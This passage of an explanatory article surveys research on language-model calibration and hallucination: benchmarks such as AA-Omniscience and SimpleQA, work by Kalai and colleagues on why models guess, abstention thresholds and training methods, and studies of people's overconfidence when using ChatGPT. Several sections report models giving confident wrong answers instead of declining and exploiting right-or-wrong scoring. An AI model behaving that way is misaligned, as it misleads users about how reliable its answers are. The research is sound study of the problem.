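- Questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

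Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

The paper also gives a human score of 0.105, almost level with the best models. This score comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Someone who is right with frequency *a*, and states exactly that figure as their confidence every time, gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so constant confidence would have produced a score of about 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, for which the same calculation gives 0.14. The volunteer therefore gained much more than Gemini did from telling good answers from bad ones,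 and Gemini made up for this by answering more questions correctly. Looking things up on the internet presumably made it easier for the volunteer to judge whether an answer was right.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that accuracy and calibration can come apart, because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, and its Brier score equalled the best one to three decimal places. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a better example of poor calibration. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little in between, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial puzzles and on finding words in books.

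The results on the unanswerable questions were more encouraging. Models generally stated 25% confidence, as they should when they have no information. They were right far more often than that, which made them underconfident. This may be a flaw in the questions, since one person made up all the answer options and the true one may have looked the most plausible. Even so, these models could report ignorance when the prompt asked for a probability and the question was plainly unanswerable. They were overconfident on questions that look answerable, which people are also more likely to ask at work.

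More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on its standard one and 0.121 on its high one, where lower is better. Larger models also scored better than smaller ones of the same generation from the same company. But newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. A firm that reads about a company's best model and then buys its cheap, fast one may get far worse calibration than it expects.

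There is also some evidence that reasoning does not improve a model's judgement of what it knows. The paper cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Such training may well make a model better at estimating probabilities but also more likely to attempt every question.

### When a model is allowed to decline

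The prompts in both of these studies asked for an answer and a probability, but a model at work can also say that it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so when they should. Its authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy.

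Unlike the multiple-choice tests, AA-Omniscience requires a short written answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models had no access to the internet or other tools. The prompt told them that they should answer only if confident and that declining was better than being wrong. A separate model marked each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

A right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1, and a partly right or declined one 0. The main score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100:

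score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Under this rule, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that could judge its chances perfectly would have an expected score of at least zero, because it could decline every other question. Yet only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

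Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which counts only the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

This explains how a model can lead on accuracy and still have a very high hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, days after the benchmark. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above the previous record, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, the model answered 53 correctly and about 41 wrongly (88% of the remaining 47), and it declined or partly answered the other six. These figures give a score of about 53 − 41 = 12. The published score is 13 because the percentages are rounded.

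The same arithmetic gives the number of wrong answers for other models, such as Claude 4.1 Opus, which has an accuracy of 36% and a score of 4.8.

| Model, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 46% |
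| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |

The last two columns measure different things. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. A reader who already has an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the last column is closer to that. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most of the questions it could not answer correctly and had the lowest hallucination rate of the five models. But it could answer so few correctly that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, and its answers were the most reliable of the five.

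The benchmark uses questions that only an expert could answer, so these percentages don't measure how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. They do show that knowing more and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that larger models tend to be more accurate but don't tend to have lower hallucination rates.

### A year of progress

Of 40 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, four scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, and the best score was 13. In early September 2026, the benchmark still had 6,000 questions, and its results page listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

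In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the November results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company warns that most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so the earlier score of 13 isn't directly comparable with the 54. The rise from 13 to 44 is a fairer comparison.

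Even that rise may somewhat overstate the improvement. The original developers tested candidate questions on 2025 models and kept those that were hard enough, which put those models at a disadvantage against later ones with different gaps in their knowledge. Training on leaked questions seems a less likely explanation. If model developers had trained on the questions that are public, models should do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

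Models have clearly become more accurate, but their progress in declining to answer when they would be wrong varies a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 68%. Its score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it gives a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly 70% of the questions it doesn't get right. That is better than Gemini 3 Pro's 88% a year earlier, but Fable 5.1 still usually guesses. Its score improved mostly because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess on.

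Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and score of 54 imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, with the rest declined or partly right. That is about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would be better only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. That might be true for someone collecting ideas to look up later, but it is very unlikely for someone writing a legal brief.

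MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Developers also have some reason to put accuracy first, because Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of a low hallucination rate in its general ranking of AI models. This is still stricter than counting only right answers, which does not penalise wrong guesses.

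### From test questions to open-ended work

One of the options in a multiple-choice question is guaranteed to be right, so a model can rule out the others and be justifiably sure of the one that remains. A doctor or an engineer has no such guarantee, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has listed. AA-Omniscience has no list of options, but each of its questions still has a single short answer that someone already knows.

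One confidence figure cannot cover the many separate claims in a long document. Suppose a memo makes 50 factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole memo is correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated on each statement, the memo would probably contain a mistake. A single figure of 98% for the memo would be badly misleading, and 36% would be accurate but wouldn't help the reader find the mistake.

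Michael and colleagues also asked the models for an honest probability for each answer, and Jackson and colleagues told them that declining to answer was better than being wrong. A manager who asks for a summary of a market probably does neither, so the models may have been more open about their doubts in these tests than they are in ordinary use.

Test scoring can also fail to credit a good admission of doubt. In 54 cases, the models that Michael and colleagues tested hedged with a reply such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The researchers thought this promising but had no rule for scoring these replies, so they left them out. There were too few to affect the averages, but their exclusion shows how a test built around one answer and one number can miss the behaviour that an organisation might most want.

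The tests are harder than real work in some ways. AA-Omniscience doesn't let models search, whereas many office products can look up documents before they answer. Searching should help with facts that are easy to find, though legal research tools that do it still make errors.

The exact percentages from these tests are unlikely to hold for open-ended work, but the hard-easy effect probably will, because it appears in both people and models, and on tasks as different as solving logic puzzles and estimating life expectancy. If so, a model's tone or stated confidence will be least reliable on the unusual problems where it errs most often.

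Benchmark makers have begun to test longer pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models carry out 120 legal tasks. The latest edition compares each document with the source material and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. This is much closer to what a law firm needs to know, but it measures errors, not confidence. Measuring overconfidence would also require the model to mark the statements it was unsure of, so that a lawyer could check whether most of the errors were among them.

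## Why do models guess, and can they be trained to say they do not know?

On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, most of the models tested in 2025 would have scored better by declining every question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this guessing in two steps. After the first stage of training, a model makes some false statements even if all the training text is true. Later stages could remove many of them, but developers judge their models mainly by tests on which a guess can earn points and "I don't know" cannot. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

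### False statements from true text

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the text it is trained on. Suppose that text is all true and contains many people's birthdays. The model learns that a date follows the words "was born on". It can also learn Einstein's birthday, because it appears often. If someone's birthday is missing from the text, the model cannot work it out from a pattern, so it spreads its probability over many dates and writes one that is almost certainly wrong.

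A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid this error, but it would match the training text poorly, and pretraining optimises for that match.

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They then prove that

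error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can only guess whether a given date is right, so its error rate in judging dates is near 50%. The second term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term compares how often the model's own text and the training text pass the cutoff, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. So a model that states such birthdays will get nearly all of them wrong.

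The proof also implies, as a rule of thumb, that the share of false statements about arbitrary facts like these should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it.

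The rule does not explain invented references, such as the non-existent book in the Deloitte report. Scholars list their publications on web pages and in CVs, and others cite them, so most references should appear more than once. Yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the Nature version that references are a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

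A model can also be badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1.

Hallucination is still avoidable. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The proof applies to models fresh from pretraining, and developers then train them further, partly to remove false statements.

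### Why guessing wins on a right-or-wrong test

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. Letting the model search the web does not change this, because a guess still scores better whenever the search finds nothing. Students in an exam face the same choice between guessing and admitting they don't know, as do employees whose managers reward a quick answer.

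Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten popular benchmarks give credit for answering "I don't know". Nine give none, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10 and may give partial credit. However, its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for an error, came out two months after the survey.

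OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows the effect with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method that reduces errors would do well on such a ranking. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, then had each model answer every question twice and decline if its two answers were inconsistent. The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores, so each could be off by a point.

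| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

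This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores. That is plausible, but they did not train a model under different scoring to see what would change. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below an older model on accuracy, so developers can accept such a loss when they want to. Kalai and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the people who write benchmarks, and OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it decides what its own models are trained to do.

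### The confidence threshold

The obvious remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. An answer that has probability *p* of being right is then worth, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). So a test designer who wants answers only above some probability *t* should set the penalty at

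*L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This probability *t* is the confidence threshold. The table shows what an answer is worth at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Answer 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The Nature version has 3.)

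An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving at the first two thresholds, but at 0.9 it does more harm than good. The formula can also be used to calculate the threshold from the harm. If an error does 24 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 24 ÷ 25, or 96%. Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers.

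A threshold only helps a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right. If a model estimates that chance at 90% but is right 60% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. High penalties for wrong answers therefore reveal overconfidence that a test scored only as right or wrong would miss.

### Does training on human ratings inflate confidence?

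The people who rate a model's answers, often by comparing them in pairs, cannot always check the facts. If they tend to pick the more confident answer when they are unsure, training on their ratings will make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

There is some evidence that confidence does rise at this stage. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report showing the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward, here based largely on human ratings). The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the finished model was less so.

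Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Overconfidence rose in all four families during the stage that trains on preferences between answers, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

Other findings make this look less serious. Moon undid most of the damage with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's internal scores by the same number to make its probabilities less extreme. The training had exaggerated the models' confidence but done little harm to their ability to tell better answers from worse ones. On a separate test that penalised errors, all four model families scored better after the preference stage. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations, including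 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Both measurements concern probabilities inside the model, which most users never see, so they don't show how much more confident its wording became. They also don't show that raters' preference for confident wording was the cause. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings of equally accurate answers, rewarding confident wording in only one copy.

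### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can use it to decide when to guess, as a student can when told that wrong answers lose marks. When the rubric gave no credit for declining to answer, GPT-5-mini got more answers right than o4-mini, so GPT-5-mini's tendency to decline had hidden how many questions it could answer correctly.

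With a 1-point penalty for errors, the four models in the experiment also scored better when the prompt stated the penalty, although the scoring was the same either way. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. Gemini 3 Pro gained least, from 0.43 to 0.46. When the prompt stated the rule, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, so using it no longer put a developer at a disadvantage.

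But the models still answered too often when the penalty for errors was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the models had been instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right.

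In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it will score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%, because at 70% the average score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as for "I don't know". They also ask the model for its confidence and give it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

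I-CALM tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. In the table of GPT-5 mini results below, the first three columns are derived from the published rates, and the last applies I-CALM's payoffs to them.

| GPT-5 mini, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 0.45 |
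| Answers with the highest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.34 |

Compared with asking the bare question, I-CALM removed 32 wrong answers and lost nine right ones, a large improvement. Yet under the payoffs in its own prompt, declining every question would have scored 0.40, more than I-CALM did. About 64% of its answers were right, below the 70% needed for answering to match declining.

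The plain instruction to say "I don't know" scored highest here. Zong and colleagues object that it makes models decline far too often, and it did lead GPT-5 mini to withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. That is a good objection when errors do little harm, but a lawyer might well accept the lost answers to get six wrong ones instead of 20. Their stronger objection is that the instruction's effect is unpredictable across models. Given the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

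Zong and colleagues test whether a model declines the right questions by making it give a best guess after each refusal. They subtract the share of correct answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. Across three models, I-CALM did 28.7% better on this measure than the strongest alternative that answered as many questions. On GPT-5 mini, however, it did slightly worse than asking for a confidence figure and keeping the surest answers.

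### Training on confidence as well as correctness

Prompts don't change the model itself, but developers can also train it to decline to answer. R-Tuning builds training examples in which the model should admit uncertainty on questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, whether the model was guessing or completely confident.

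Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. With *c* for the model's confidence, the reward is

- 1 − ½(1 − *c*)² for a right answer
- −1 − ½*c*² for a wrong answer

A wrong answer loses about 1.13 points at 50% confidence and about 1.41 points at 90%. A model cannot score well here by deliberately giving wrong answers at 0% confidence, even though that earns a perfect Brier score, because every wrong answer loses at least 1 point.

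The reward for declining depends on how well the model does on the same question. During training, the model produces several responses to each question. With the method's default settings, declining earns about 0.44 points if the model gets one response right and five wrong, and loses the same amount if it gets five right and one wrong. The model therefore learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone having to label in advance what it knows.

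Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced expected calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. The models were given documents to read before answering, as in many office products. Confidence here means the average probability the model assigns to the words it produces. A user who sees only the text would not see this number, but would still benefit from the model's better choice of when to decline.

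### Declining more is not the same as obeying a threshold

A model that declines more often after being told the scoring rule may be comparing its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon set out to distinguish between these explanations. His main tests used 12 versions of small open models, three from each of the four families.

With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. A model that followed the threshold rule should decline at least as often when the threshold is higher. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of questions declined by 5.5 points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it.

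Moon also checked whether models' decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the number in the prompt changes its estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions failed this check.

Moon tested whether the models ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate of their chances of being correct. He showed each model an answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but even they hardly adjusted to the threshold when deciding about their own answers.

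These results may not apply to the strongest models. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose, though not enough. Moon's study has a single author and used only questions with short factual answers. His findings are still a good reason not to judge a product only by how often it says "I don't know". A buyer should also check whether it declines more often when errors have worse consequences, and whether it declines the questions it would get wrong.

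Training on thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. The training was also fragile, because at 0.75 the model answered 1% of questions, but over 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction undid this too. Qwen2.5-7B learned better from the original two thresholds, and at 0.75 it scored higher than it would have by declining every question.

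A more dependable method is to take the decision away from the model. Software can collect an answer to every question, ask the model in a new chat whether that answer is correct, and convert the model's probability of "yes" into a realistic figure by comparison with past results. It then shows only the answers above the threshold. In Moon's tests this gave the following averages:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
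| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

Because the software enforces the threshold, raising it cannot increase the share of questions answered. But the conversion has to be fitted on questions like the ones people will ask. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, it let through too many errors, and at a threshold of 0.75 it did worse than declining every question. In his test on OLMo 3, 100 questions with known answers were too few to fit the conversion, and 200 gave a small gain. Many firms could collect 200 such questions from their own past work.

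### Reasoning models and questions without answers

All of these tests use questions that have an answer. At work, people also ask questions that have none, because a detail is missing, a premise is false or the question is a matter of opinion. AbstentionBench, which tests these cases, found that training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model in this situation often answers a slightly different question. If asked how long a delivery will take without being told the distance, it might assume a distance and calculate carefully from there. The paper's method gives the model the written reasoning without the question and asks it to reconstruct the question. If the reconstruction differs from the original, the system declines to answer. This method made better decisions about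 when to decline than five existing methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and data set.

Their results also complicate the finding about reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning. Under four of the five existing methods, the reasoning version made better decisions overall. This may be partly because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer to decline, and most of the data sets contained only answerable questions. The results therefore do not overturn AbstentionBench, but they do suggest that the harm from reasoning depends on the kind of question and on whether a separate system decides when to decline.

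Unanswerable questions remain the harder problem. The five existing methods did 14 to 20 points worse on data sets that included them, depending on the subject, while the reconstruction method did 3 to 7 points worse.

### What developers ask of their models, and whether users would accept it

OpenAI's Model Spec is the document in which the company describes how its models should behave. OpenAI summarises it as saying that it is better to "indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification" than to give confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, also calls for calibrated confidence and openness about uncertainty.

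In tests, models fall short of both standards. On SimpleQA, without special instructions, GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to its standard, declining about 33%, but it still answered 30% incorrectly.

The Model Spec is also too vague to determine when a model should decline to answer. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A penalty of 0.01 for an error would be consistent with that ranking but would justify every answer with more than a 1% chance of being right.

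A commercial objection to stricter standards is that people may abandon a model that often declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers 99 and its GPT-5-thinking-mini answers 48. GPT-5-thinking-mini gives only two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so most professionals should prefer it. But users notice a refusal immediately, whereas they may discover an error weeks later or never. Kalai and colleagues did not study how users would respond, so the size of this effect is unknown.

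The usual reply is that the confidence threshold can depend on the use. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A brainstorming tool could answer at 30% confidence and a tool for legal citations only at 95%. This would answer much of the objection, since a company need not make every product equally cautious. Choosing a threshold is harder for a general chatbot, because users rarely say how much harm an error would do them, and Moon's results suggest that some models would not adjust properly even if they did.

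A model can also hedge instead of refusing to answer, so users still get correct answers that a refusal would withhold. Kalai and colleagues recommend extending tests to handle wording such as "I would guess".

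## What does using AI do to people's sense of what they know?

Even if a model declined to answer whenever it should, its user would still have to judge whether its other answers were good enough to pass on. That judgement depends on how well she thinks she and the tool are doing together. In several recent experiments, researchers tested this sense by asking people how sure they were of their answers, or how many they thought they had got right, and then marking the answers.

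### Higher scores and the same overestimate

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people in the United States to answer 20 logic questions from the law-school entrance test. A ChatGPT window running GPT-4o appeared next to each question, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. On average, they got 13.0 questions right but believed they had got 16.5 right.

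The researchers compared the ChatGPT users with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. Those people averaged 9.5, about 3.5 points lower than the ChatGPT users. In a statistical model that separates skill from bias, the ChatGPT users' tendency to overestimate their scores was about twice as strong as the comparison group's. But the two samples came from different studies, so something other than ChatGPT could explain the difference.

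The researchers then ran another experiment, with 452 people and its own comparison group. This time they promised everyone a bonus of up to £0.50 for estimating their score accurately.

| | Average score out of 20 | Believed score | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores on these questions by about the same amount with or without ChatGPT, which raised actual scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of them by 3.5. One of the paper's listed findings is that AI "leads to overestimation of performance", but this comparison doesn't support that.

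The comparison has a weakness. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only five from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush also misjudge their scores, the remaining groups are not quite alike. The comparison is still much better evidence than one that uses a sample collected by other researchers.

ChatGPT made people surer of their individual answers, both right and wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without AI gave an average confidence of 78 to the answers they got right and 73 to the ones they got wrong. With ChatGPT, the averages were 86 and 83. So people were surer of the wrong answers they reached with ChatGPT than of the right answers they reached alone.

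People using ChatGPT were no worse than those without it at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but both groups were poor at it. When one right and one wrong answer by the same person are compared at random, the right answer had the higher confidence about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who checks only the answers she feels unsure about will therefore miss many of her errors.

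### Confidence in oneself or in the tool?

After finishing, participants in the experiment with 246 people also estimated what ChatGPT would have scored alone. Their average estimate was more than 17 out of 20, but ChatGPT averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. They estimated their own score with its help at 16.5, close to their estimate for ChatGPT. Much of their overconfidence may therefore have come from overestimating ChatGPT.

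Participants also estimated what they would score without AI. The average estimate was 11.6 both before and after the test. That was probably too high, since the earlier sample averaged 9.5, but about 40 minutes with ChatGPT did not make people think they were any better at logic. However, participants may simply have repeated their first estimate, and one session is little evidence of what happens after months of use.

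Most participants added little of their own. The participants sent almost 12,000 messages, and about three quarters were near-copies of the questions. The researchers classed 145 of the 246 participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, based on the participants' descriptions of how they used it. On average, participants scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone.

If people's estimates of their own scores mostly reflect their trust in the tool, the size of the overestimate depends on how good the tool is. GPT-4o got about 68% of these questions right. Some later models solve at least 95% of another kind of law-school logic puzzle. Someone who copied the answers of a tool that good and believed she had got 17 out of 20 would be underestimating her score.

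### Does knowing about AI help?

Fernandes and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to rate their own AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments, which account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated technical understanding was unrelated to how many questions people got right.

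Nobody tested what the participants knew about AI, so those who generally rate themselves highly would have reported both more knowledge and higher scores. The result therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it does suggest that a manager should not treat an employee's claim to understand AI as evidence that she judges its answers well.

The experiments also bear on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves more than people who do well. The effect appeared among people without AI, but the researchers' statistical model showed no clear sign of it among ChatGPT users. One likely reason is that the users' scores clustered around the score ChatGPT gets alone, which left smaller differences in performance to misjudge. In a simpler comparison, the lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users still overestimated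 themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter, so the claim that AI removes the effect depends on the statistical model.

### When the AI is wrong and people may decline

Participants in these experiments had to answer every question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) instead told people that they could decline. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using the same six questions about small visual details in films. One question was what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

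The researchers chose such details because people rarely write about them online, so a model trained on text is likely to make something up. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name. In Study 1a, it answered live when participants asked. From Study 1b onwards, participants saw one of three answers it had given earlier. For the football uniform, which is white and red, one of these answers described a bright yellow kit with black trim.

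Participants typed their answers, and the researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining to answer. They counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so the figures for declining don't include people who expressed doubt but still guessed.

The table gives the averages over all six questions. In the rows marked "money", a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents. The paper doesn't report the share of right answers for Studies 1a and 1b.

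| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

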